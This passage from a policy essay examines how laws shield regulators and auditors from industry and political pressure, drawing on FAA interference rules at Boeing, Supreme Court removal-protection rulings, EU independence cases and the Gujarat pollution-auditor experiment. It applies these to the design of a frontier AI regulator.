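For threats and harassment, the FAA does not have to prove what a manager was thinking, because the test is what a reasonable observer would infer. This test is easier to meet than the "corruptly" standard in the obstruction offences, but harder than the SEC's rule on auditors, which can apply to carelessness. For conflicting duties, intent does not matter at all, as the FAA later confirmed. If a manager gives an inspector so much production work that there is no time for a proper inspection, the conflict is interference even if the manager threatened nobody.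 The complaints about workload and dual roles in Boeing's survey fit this part of the definition better than the part about threats.

The drafting is awkward here because the law prohibits an act, but its definition describes a situation. A manager who assigns the conflicting work has presumably committed an act, but it is less clear who has when the conflict builds up gradually under several managers.

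### What the law leaves uncovered

The words "blatant or egregious" exclude much ordinary office pressure. The law might not cover a manager who mentions at every meeting that one inspector is holding up a delivery, or one who gives the best projects to inspectors who approve things quickly.

The personal ban also applies only to supervisors at the manufacturer. It does not cover a colleague of equal rank, a director who isn't an employee, or an airline executive who wants the aircraft soon. The omission of suppliers is more surprising, because the law allows a supplier's employee to join the manufacturer's unit. That inspector's boss works for the supplier, so the ban does not apply to them. The SEC's rule on auditors is broader in this respect because it can cover suppliers.

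The personal ban also excludes companies that make only engines or small aircraft, even if they are ODA holders. Section 44742 protects only unit members, so it would not protect a manager in the position of Edward Pierson, who was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory. In June 2018 he warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted employees under schedule pressure were circumventing established processes. He recommended stopping the production line, but Boeing increased production instead. The committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to either crash.

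The section does not mention retaliation, and it does nothing for an FAA specialist whose own superiors give in to the company.

### How the FAA applies it

Congress also restored some of the control over individual inspectors that the FAA had given up in 2005. Under section 44741 of the U.S. Code, the FAA must approve anyone selected since January 2022 before they can join a unit that works on design. The company still nominates the candidates. The FAA sets minimum qualifications, taking into account technical skill, knowledge of the rules, any recent enforcement record and moral character. It has 30 days to approve or reject each person, and may withdraw an approval at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. The inspector can appeal within the FAA but not to a court. The FAA may not hand this power of approval back to the companies.

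This gives inspectors a reason to care about the FAA's opinion of them, much as the older system did. It works only partly, because the company still pays and promotes them. The 30-day limit could also lead a thinly staffed agency to approve people without much scrutiny. Congress authorised $3 million a year for the work until 2028 and requires the FAA to brief it twice a year on delays, rejections and staffing problems.

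The FAA filled some of the gaps in section 44742 through a series of one-year notices, starting with *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference with ODA Unit Members* (2022). The notices applied to all ODA holders, including those that don't make large aircraft, although the personal penalty did not. They treated reprisal as a form of interference, so a company could not safely cut an inspector's pay or move them to another site for reporting a concern. The notices also imposed several duties on companies:

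- ask every unit member once a year, anonymously, about interference that nobody has reported
- tell the FAA about any allegation within two business days
- finish investigating within 30 days, unless the FAA allows longer, and report the results within another 15
- have senior managers sign a promise to protect unit members from interference and reprisal
- let unit members talk to the FAA directly, whether to seek advice or to report interference

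The right to talk to the FAA may be the most valuable of these, because it addresses the problem the committee and the review team found in the MAX's certification. Inspectors who can call an FAA engineer don't first have to persuade their own managers that a matter is worth raising.

In 2022 the FAA team that oversaw a company could accept on its own the company's finding that no interference had occurred. The next year the FAA created an Interference Review Team to check such findings against the facts. This is a sensible precaution, because officials who deal with a company every day may become too ready to believe it.

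However, the first two notices required a full investigation if the anonymous survey pointed to unreported interference. The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) called that requirement an error and removed it, so companies only had to evaluate the survey data. An anonymous answer may well contain too little detail to investigate. But anonymous surveys are meant for people who are afraid to make a formal report, and Boeing's 2016 survey showed how much pressure can exist among them.

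The 2024 notice was set to expire in September 2025. The FAA planned to move most of its contents into the agency's standing order on delegation.

### The 2025 penalty

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It found that a Boeing employee from outside the ODA unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The FAA also found hundreds of quality violations at two factories, and it accused Boeing of presenting two unairworthy aircraft for certificates. Some of the violations related to the January 2024 accident in which a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off.

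Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026, but the payment became public only in September, through a Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg published as *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had investigated the company, called such fines "easily absorbed as the cost of doing business". The House committee put Boeing's gross profit in 2018, its best year, at nearly $20 billion, and at that rate the company would earn back the fine in about an hour and a half. The FAA replied, in effect, that it had charged the maximum the law allows, so a bigger deterrent would have to come from Congress.

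The case is only weak evidence about section 44742. The FAA's announcement does not mention the section, specify how much of the total was for interference, or name a penalty for any individual. Reuters described the inspector as the employee's co-worker. If the employee was not a supervisor, the personal ban did not apply, and the FAA could act only against the company. Still, an inspector did reach an unwelcome conclusion about an aircraft due for delivery, and the FAA found out about the pressure that followed.

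One case also cannot show how common such pressure is. The 2024 notice required FAA teams to submit a count of reported interference every quarter, even if it was zero, but did not require the agency to publish the totals. The companies' yearly surveys could show whether Boeing's figure has fallen from 39% in 2016, if Boeing or the FAA released them. Until then, it is hard to say whether the law has reduced pressure or mainly added paperwork.

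The FAA has stronger tools than fines. After the Alaska Airlines accident, it grounded 171 aircraft for inspection and limited Boeing's 737 production to 38 a month until October 2025, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). It had also taken away Boeing's authority to certify finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, and returned it only in July 2026. A company that sells every aircraft it can build probably cares much more about these measures than about a $3.1 million fine.

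### What carries over to AI

The FAA delegated work to Boeing's staff because most of the people who understood the product worked for the company, and the same is true of frontier AI developers. A regulator short of specialists might therefore authorise a developer's own staff to make some safety findings for it, or place outside evaluators inside the company. Either arrangement would need the protections that the FAA added after the crashes. The regulator should approve the evaluators and be able to remove them, and the evaluators should be able to talk to the regulator without asking permission. The rule on conflicting duties would also suit AI developers, because an engineer responsible for both launching a model on time and certifying it as safe has a conflict of interest even if nobody threatens them.

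The FAA's division of work would be harder to copy. The agency planned to delegate the review of familiar designs and keep novel ones for itself, and the 737 MAX shows the danger of leaving a novel feature to the company. With frontier models, nearly everything that worries a regulator is novel. A regulator that reviewed all of it would need most of the specialists it had hoped to avoid hiring.

Aviation also has settled standards, so an inspector who refuses to sign off an aircraft can usually cite a written requirement that it does not meet. This makes the refusal easier to defend and improper pressure easier to recognise. An AI evaluator would have fewer such requirements to cite, so a manager could more easily pass off pressure as honest disagreement. Written standards do not guarantee safety, though. After the crashes, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had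 complied with the regulations.

The other big difference is that Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft without a certificate, so an inspector's refusal can stop a sale. Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor the US Commerce Department's testing centre can block a model's release. If legislators copied section 44742 without creating such a power, a developer's managers would have no need to pressure an evaluator, because they could release the model anyway. An aircraft also carries no airline passengers until it is certified, whereas a developer can use a model inside the company long before releasing it. A certificate required only at release would come too late to cover that internal use.

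## Appointment, dismissal and instructions: pressure that comes through the government

If a regulator can block a model's release, the developer has a strong reason to appeal to the politicians who oversee the regulator, as Fannie Mae did with its regulator, OFHEO. The developer can ask a minister or president to dismiss the regulator's director or to tell her what to decide.

A company's request for the government to intervene with a regulator can sound respectable. A developer might tell a minister that a delayed release will lead to job losses or help a foreign rival, and the minister might agree without feeling that he has done anyone a favour. Obstruction offences rarely apply, because companies may lawfully ask politicians for help. The protections against this kind of pressure therefore limit what the government can do to a regulator after a company has asked.

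### Rules that limit ministers

Removal protection lets a government dismiss an official only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. It works only if a court can check whether the cause is genuine, because a minister can nearly always find some fault with an official.

A fixed term should keep an official's job safe until a set date. The EU's electricity directive sets terms of five to seven years for the board members of energy regulators and allows one renewal. A member who hopes for renewal has to keep the government's goodwill towards the end of the first term, so a single long term protects members better. Staggered terms, which end in different years, stop a new government from replacing the whole board at once.

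The law can also split the power of appointment. American presidents nominate the heads of most federal agencies and the Senate confirms them, so a company that wants a sympathetic regulator needs both to agree. But the company's allies in the Senate can also block a strict nominee.

Other rules limit the instructions ministers can give. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act lets ministers give the Health and Safety Executive general directions, but not directions about enforcement in a particular case. Where ministers can still give directions, the law can require them to publish each one, which would expose any that favoured a particular company. Neither rule does much to prevent informal pressure, such as a telephone call.

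All of these rules depend heavily on protection from dismissal. A minister who can dismiss the regulator at will seldom needs to give her an instruction, and he can end her fixed term whenever he likes. American law protected the heads of many federal agencies from dismissal at will for 91 years, until the Supreme Court removed most of that protection in June 2026.

### The rule from 1935

The protection rested on a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute, a president could remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey, without alleging any of these. After Humphrey died, his estate pursued his claim for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously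 for the estate. It held that Congress could limit the President's power to remove FTC commissioners because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

Removal protection is meant to secure impartial regulation, but it protects whoever holds the post, including someone the industry would have chosen. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in his concurring opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Humphrey, a beneficiary of the rule, had close connections with lumber companies in the north-west that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

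The Court narrowed the rule years before abandoning it. In 2020 it struck down the removal protection of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director. The next year, as the law firm Paul Weiss recounts, it did the same for the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which had replaced OFHEO as Fannie Mae's regulator. That agency therefore lost its protection against removal by the president five years before most of the other regulators that had it.

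### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three.

Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion starts from the Constitution's statement that "the executive Power" belongs to one President. Roberts reasoned that the President cannot enforce the laws alone, so he needs officers, who use his power rather than their own. Voters can hold him responsible for what they do only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found support for this view in debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case about a dismissed postmaster.

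He then asked whether the FTC uses executive power. The agency makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. The majority called all three powers executive and dismissed the 1935 Court's labels, "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", as a way of avoiding the question. It overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

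Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution never mentions a presidential power to dismiss officials. Congress had protected members of regulatory commissions since 1887, in laws signed by presidents of both parties. She also argued that other safeguards weaken without removal protection. A law may reserve some seats for the opposition party, but a president can empty them and cut short any term. The FTC had only two commissioners left when the Court ruled.

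The majority in *Slaughter* said that freeing an agency from the President tends to make it more subservient to Congress. OFHEO's experience gives this some support, since Fannie Mae did much of its lobbying in Congress. But the company also sought help from the Treasury, and stronger presidential control would have made lobbying the Treasury more useful. A firm trying to influence a commission through Congress needs the cooperation of many legislators, whereas under *Slaughter* it may need to persuade only the President.

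The ruling reaches well beyond the FTC. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that the President can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of commissions at will. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose protection is now vulnerable. People who want a strong AI regulator often cite that commission as a model. The Court later declined to review the dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, according to The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies*.

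### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Supreme Court left the central bank protected in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). President Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. She denied them, and the Court voted five to four to let her stay in her post while she challenged her removal.

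The majority upheld the protection mainly on historical grounds. The first Congress created a national bank whose directors answered to private stockholders, and a second bank followed with similar independence. In the majority's view, these banks show that the founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy, and the Federal Reserve continues their tradition.

The Court also said that removal protection requires the President to tell a governor what the evidence against her is and let her answer it, at least in writing. It did not fully define "cause", but it set what it called a "substantial threshold". In a passage quoted in Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*, Roberts wrote that without that threshold, any alleged misstep "could provide a ready pretext for a governor's removal", and that the governor would bear this in mind when voting.

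That reasoning would apply equally to an official deciding whether to license an AI model. It also shows why a hearing matters. The accusation against Cook came from the head of another agency, but a company could also search an official's past for something to give the President.

But an AI agency would have trouble claiming the same exception. The Congressional Research Service suggests in *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) that the Court may look for founding-era precedents before it protects officials at any other agency from removal, and an AI regulator has no obvious eighteenth-century precedent.

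Even the Federal Reserve's exception has critics on both sides of the Court. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who was in the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) reports that Kagan had called an earlier version of the exception a "puzzle" because the Federal Reserve's independence had the same legal basis as that of other agencies. Lev Menand, a law professor at Columbia, objects in a podcast described in the National Law Review's *The Supreme Court Opinions in Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook* that the early institutions were banks, whereas much of the Federal Reserve Board's work is regulating banks. Congress would be unwise to design an AI agency around an exception that looks this fragile even for the Federal Reserve.

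### What Congress can still do for an AI agency

Congress probably can no longer protect the leaders of an agency from being fired at will if the agency makes binding rules for AI developers, decides cases against them or sues them. The majority said that an agency uses executive power whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. An order forbidding a company to release a model would surely count as a use of that power. The President could also fire at will an official inside a department, such as the Under Secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act.

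Writing the protection into the law anyway could backfire. A developer that disliked an order might ask a court to overturn it, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional. Courts have usually struck out the removal clause and left the rest of the agency intact, but the Supreme Court did not decide that question in *Slaughter*. Even if the lawsuit failed, it could delay the order.

The Congressional Research Service lists several things that Congress can still do:

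- require the Senate to confirm the agency's leaders
- require a minimum number of members, or quorum, before a commission can act
- require more than a simple majority for certain decisions
- lay down procedures that the agency must follow
- give the agency fewer powers, or take powers back

Voting rules would help less than they seem to. Suppose an AI commission had five seats, three of them for the President's party, and needed four votes to license a dangerous model. The President could not get the licence through without one opposition member, provided that the law required four votes however many members remained in office. But he could dismiss enough members to leave the commission without a quorum. That would hurt the developer if the law forbade release without a licence, but help it if developers could release models until the commission objected.

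Procedural requirements are more promising. Congress could require the agency to publish its test results and explain any decision that departs from them. A president could still replace the director, but the new director would have to defend any such decision in public and perhaps in court. These requirements help mainly when the agency acts. If it drops an investigation, which is often all the company wanted, courts will rarely order it to continue, because the executive chooses whom to pursue.

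Congress might also be able to create an institute whose director the President could not dismiss, if the institute only tested models and reported to Congress, leaving enforcement to someone else. The Supreme Court distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. The National Data Guardian, which the Tony Blair Institute proposed as a model for Britain, divides the work in much the same way. It is unclear whether the institute could also compel developers to give it access, because that begins to look like executing a law against private parties. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to lose their independence, so she at least did not assume that investigators were safe.

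The majority also did not say whether its reasoning extends to junior officers and civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad". A government scientist who suffered retaliation for reporting pressure could normally take her case to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The National Law Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders* warns that a president could now dismiss the board members who would hear her complaint and replace them with loyalists.

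*Slaughter* does not bind the states because it concerns the President's powers under the federal Constitution. A state could therefore protect the head of its own AI regulator from dismissal if the state's constitution allowed it.

### A president's promise

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026) proposes a commission of perhaps five members with power to investigate developers, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, thinks there is a good argument for making the commission independent, but doubts that Congress still can after the ruling. He suggests that the President could instead publicly agree to dismiss members only for cause. He concedes that nobody could enforce the promise, but says it "could be important".

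A president's promise not to dismiss commissioners could help, because a president who broke it would have to explain why, and the dismissal would attract more attention than usual. But the promise is weakest when the commission most needs it, because a president who wanted to rescue a large company from an unwelcome order would weigh a few days of bad headlines against jobs, investment and perhaps donations. His successor would not have made the promise. Such a promise also looks unlikely. In September 2026, days after Sunstein's article appeared, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

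### Giving the work to a private body

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis concludes that the federal government is the wrong place to look for independence. He observes that every current proposal ultimately depends on an official whom the President can fire. These proposals include Senator John Thune's office with power to block releases and the Treasury's idea of a private regulator reporting to a Treasury official. Gadinis argues that developers already have internal safety procedures but lack a written standard from outside and auditors who check whether each company followed it.

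His model is international accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write accounting standards, and they ran it as a club for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the board that writes the standards separated from the industry that paid for it. Its members worked full time, gave up their links to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

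This is a well-tested way of keeping both firms and politicians away from the people who write the rules. But the club reformed because the SEC could withhold recognition of its standards. A private AI board would also need a public authority to make its standards matter, and in the United States that authority would answer to the President. He could not dismiss the board's members, but his officials could stop recognising their standards. Accountants could also codify decades of practice, whereas nobody yet knows which tests would show that a frontier model is safe.

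The Treasury's idea resembles the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization that makes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. The idea faces another constitutional limit, which is that Congress may let a private body help an agency regulate only if the agency keeps control of the final decisions. Two recent cases show roughly how much control the agency must keep.

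In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA's attempt to expel a brokerage firm without prior SEC review was probably unconstitutional. An expelled firm generally has to stop trading at once, before the SEC can review the decision. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for seeking review had passed, but let the rest of the disciplinary proceedings continue. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company works out how much money the scheme needs. The Court accepted the company's role because it only advised the Federal Communications Commission, which made the decision.

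A private AI regulator could therefore write draft standards, run tests and recommend penalties. Ordering the withdrawal of a model would be much riskier legally unless a federal agency could review the order before it took effect. Firmer agency supervision makes the arrangement safer in court, but it also makes it easier for the President to change the outcome through the agency.

Making a regulator legally private does not guarantee its members protection from dismissal either. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up the board that oversees American auditors as a non-profit corporation outside the government, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated its members as government officers because the government appointed them and they used government power. The Court struck down part of their protection against removal.

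### "Complete independence" in the European Union

The EU's highest court has come close to the opposite view. German state governments used to supervise the authorities that checked how private companies handled personal data. An EU directive required these authorities to act with "complete independence". Germany argued that this meant independence from the companies, and that state supervision only ensured the authorities obeyed the law.

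In *Commission v. Germany* (C-518/07), decided in 2010, the Court of Justice held that "complete" independence included independence from the state. The risk of political influence was enough to breach this requirement, without proof that any minister had interfered, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to please the people supervising it. The court also described how companies' interests could reach the regulator through a state government, which might favour businesses important to the local economy or want access to the data they held. A government that buys a developer's models, or hopes the developer will build a data centre, has the same conflict of interest.

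In 2012 the court ruled against Austria because its data protection commission had an office inside the Federal Chancellery and was run day to day by a federal civil servant. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection supervisor's term early as part of a reorganisation. The court reasoned that if a government could do that, every supervisor would work under the threat of early removal. Article 52 of the GDPR bars these officials from taking instructions, and the regulation now allows them to be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job.

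In the second German case, C-718/18, the federal government had issued regulations on how to calculate the charges for using gas and electricity networks, and the energy regulator had to apply them. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that EU law reserved deciding the method for the regulator. The government had broken the law even though it had issued general rules and had not interfered in individual cases. The ruling protects the regulator from a network company that lobbies ministers for a generous formula, but it also prevents elected ministers from setting a formula that affects household bills.

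These rulings apply only where EU legislation demands that degree of independence. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, a weaker phrase than "complete independence". The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission.

### Canada's commissioner inside the ministry

Canada's government proposed almost none of these protections. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill introduced in 2022, would have created an AI and Data Commissioner. The industry minister, whose department's main job is to promote Canadian business, would have chosen the commissioner from that department's senior officials and decided which of his powers to delegate to that person.

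In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness complained that the regulator was "so deeply embedded within the department". The witness suggested that Parliament appoint the regulator, or that the existing Privacy Commissioner take on the work, though the risks of AI go beyond privacy. At a minimum, the witness wanted the cabinet to formally appoint the regulator, which would bring some rules and accountability.

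The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended, so nobody knows how the commissioner would have behaved. But a developer under investigation would have needed to persuade only the minister, who could have moved the commissioner to another job without the publicity of a dismissal. The UK AI Security Institute is also part of a department responsible for promoting technology. This would matter much more if the institute, which now only tests models, gained the power to forbid them.

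### The democratic objection

The case against independent regulators is that they exercise power over citizens without answering to voters. In *Slaughter*, the majority said that when officials use power badly, the people should know whom to blame and "whom to fire". Gorsuch added that even technical experts usually have to trade one value against another. This applies strongly to AI, where tests may measure how much a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, but regulators must still judge how much risk is worth accepting in exchange for cheaper software or faster medical research.

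Sotomayor replied that the FTC had never been free of politics. Presidents chose its chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected her duties, and its priorities shifted from one administration to the next. The Court of Justice gave a similar answer to Germany. Parliament can still define a regulator's powers, appoint its leaders and require reports, and courts can overturn its decisions. But Parliament loses the day-to-day control that would let a minister decide a particular company's case.

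The reply is convincing about individual cases. Voters gain little from a minister's secret power to excuse one developer, and they can't punish a favour they never hear about. The reply is less convincing about general policy, where the German energy ruling seems to go too far as a model for AI. Elected politicians should be able to decide how much risk society will accept, as long as they do it through published rules that apply to every developer. The regulator can then decide whether each model meets those rules.

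### Whether legal independence changes conduct

Political scientists have tried to measure whether regulators with stronger legal protection behave more independently. In *De Facto Independence After Delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti compared a small group of West European regulators. Unusually, he looked separately at their independence from politicians and from the firms they regulated. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age, its membership of European networks of regulators, and the number of political actors who could veto a policy change mattered more.

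Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop reached a more favourable conclusion in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), a statistical comparison of a larger set of agencies. They found that regulators with more formal independence from politicians tended to be more independent in practice. The rule of law and the number of veto players also affected how independent regulators were in practice.

The two results can be reconciled, because a legal protection can make independence more likely on average even if some agencies manage without it and others fail despite having it. Hanretty and Koop's result is the better guide to whether removal protection is worth having, because a larger sample can reveal a tendency that a few exceptions would obscure. But they studied independence from politics, so their finding does not show that the same laws protect regulators from pressure by firms. Neither study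 was an experiment, and countries that pass strong protections may already have politicians inclined to leave regulators alone.

Maggetti's finding about age is discouraging for AI, because any new regulator will start without a reputation or experienced staff of its own. His finding about networks is more useful, because governments can act on it. When a young agency shares test results with its counterparts abroad, they will notice if its conclusions suddenly change after a call from a minister.

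## Who pays the regulator and the assessor

Protecting a regulator's director from dismissal is of limited use if she cannot pay her staff. Fannie Mae worked to keep its regulator's budget dependent on annual votes in Congress. Funding matters even more for private assessors, because a firm that pays its own assessor can usually hire a different one the next year.

There are four main ways to pay for oversight, and each gives firms a different kind of influence.

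| Source of money | Who sets the amount | What a firm can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, every year | Lobby for a cut, or for conditions on the money |
| Compulsory levy | A statute, or the regulator within limits set by statute | Lobby to change the statute |
| Fee to an assessor the firm chose | The firm and the assessor, by contract | Hire a more lenient assessor |
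| Common pool, with assessors assigned | Whoever runs the pool | Put pressure on whoever runs the pool, or bribe the assessor |

### Appropriations and levies

Annual appropriations let elected politicians decide how much to spend on oversight. They also give a company a chance every year to punish a regulator it dislikes. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That is ten times the centre's present budget. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote the money each year.

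A compulsory levy funds the regulator without an annual vote. Each firm owes its share whether or not it likes the regulator's findings. People often use "industry funding" to mean both levies and voluntary contributions, but a firm can withdraw a voluntary contribution at any time.

From 1977, the Public Oversight Board oversaw American auditors with money from the accountants' own trade association. In 2000, the SEC requested special reviews of whether large firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients. The association's section for audit firms refused to pay for the reviews, and the board had no power to make it pay. The board dissolved itself in 2002, soon after the collapse of the energy company Enron had discredited this system of oversight.

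In 2002, Congress replaced the accounting profession's Public Oversight Board with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms. Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act funds the PCAOB through a compulsory levy, mainly on public companies in proportion to their market value, so the audit firms it inspects provide little of its money. The weak point is that the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the board's budget every year.

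In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, which depends on annual appropriations. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that the clause did not belong in a budget bill, and the final version omitted it. Because the board is funded by a levy, its opponents could not quietly cut its budget through the annual spending bills and had to try to close it openly. The levy could not have protected the board if Congress had been determined to close it.

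A levy on frontier developers would be a less stable source of funding than the PCAOB's levy on public companies. Thousands of companies share the cost of overseeing auditors, so losing one hardly matters. If five developers paid for an AI regulator, a single merger or relocation could leave a large hole in its budget, and knowing this could make the regulator more cautious with those firms. A statute could fix the total and redivide it among the remaining firms, or spread the levy over a wider group.

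### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay private assessors comes from a study of industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid the private firm that audited it. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

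The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all agreed privately that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements.

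Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they and the regulator changed the arrangement. They studied all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random assignment put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

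- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a small margin.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

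Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new system, the rate was about 80% lower, at roughly 5%. The two rates come from different groups of plants in the same season, not from the same plants over time.

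In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, auditing some plants that had chosen and paid them and some that had not. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants that had neither chosen nor paid them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution, and it came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the gap, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

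The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They doubted that some would work alone. An auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if assignment were not random, and a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat checks. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonuses helped, but that comparison was not randomised.

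### What it can show about AI

The result about individual audit firms is the one most likely to apply to AI. Skilled auditors gave different answers depending on who had hired them, and there is no obvious reason why AI assessors would be immune. Licensing alone may not keep assessors honest, since false reporting was widespread in Gujarat even though the regulator could already take away an auditor's certificate.

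Repeat checks would be much harder to apply to AI than to pollution. A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second laboratory can measure the same outlet a few days later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* states that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models outgrow the standard tests and change between assessments, so two honest teams might reach different conclusions. The second team would also need access to the same version of the model, which a developer has no duty to keep available unless the law requires it.

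The number of firms also matters. In the second year the researchers randomly assigned plants among 27 audit firms, which made it hard to arrange a favourable result. If there were only three or four AI assessors, a developer could court all of them. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, many organisations that assess AI are small and have insecure funding, which could make them financially dependent on the companies they assess. A common funding pool could give them steadier income and make them less dependent on developers.

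In two other respects, the Gujarat plan was easier than a permanent one would be. The researchers raised the money for the pool, so the experiment did not test whether an industry would try to control a pool it had to fund. The regulator was also willing to act on unfavorable reports, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. An honest report on an AI model would change little if nobody could act on it.

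American audit reform has never gone as far as Gujarat's experiment. The PCAOB inspects auditors, but companies still choose and pay them. Three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory auditor rotation, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The government could also do the assessing itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. It argues that an assessor chosen by the firm is likely to be lenient so that it is chosen again, while one appointed by a public body has a reason to do good work. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, particularly those that look inside the model, and leave reviews of a company's governance and security to private assessors under public supervision.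 The comparison describes who audits what and does not measure which regimes work best. It also implies that a public body would need perhaps hundreds of staff for AI auditing, more than most governments have been willing to pay for.

### Regulatory markets

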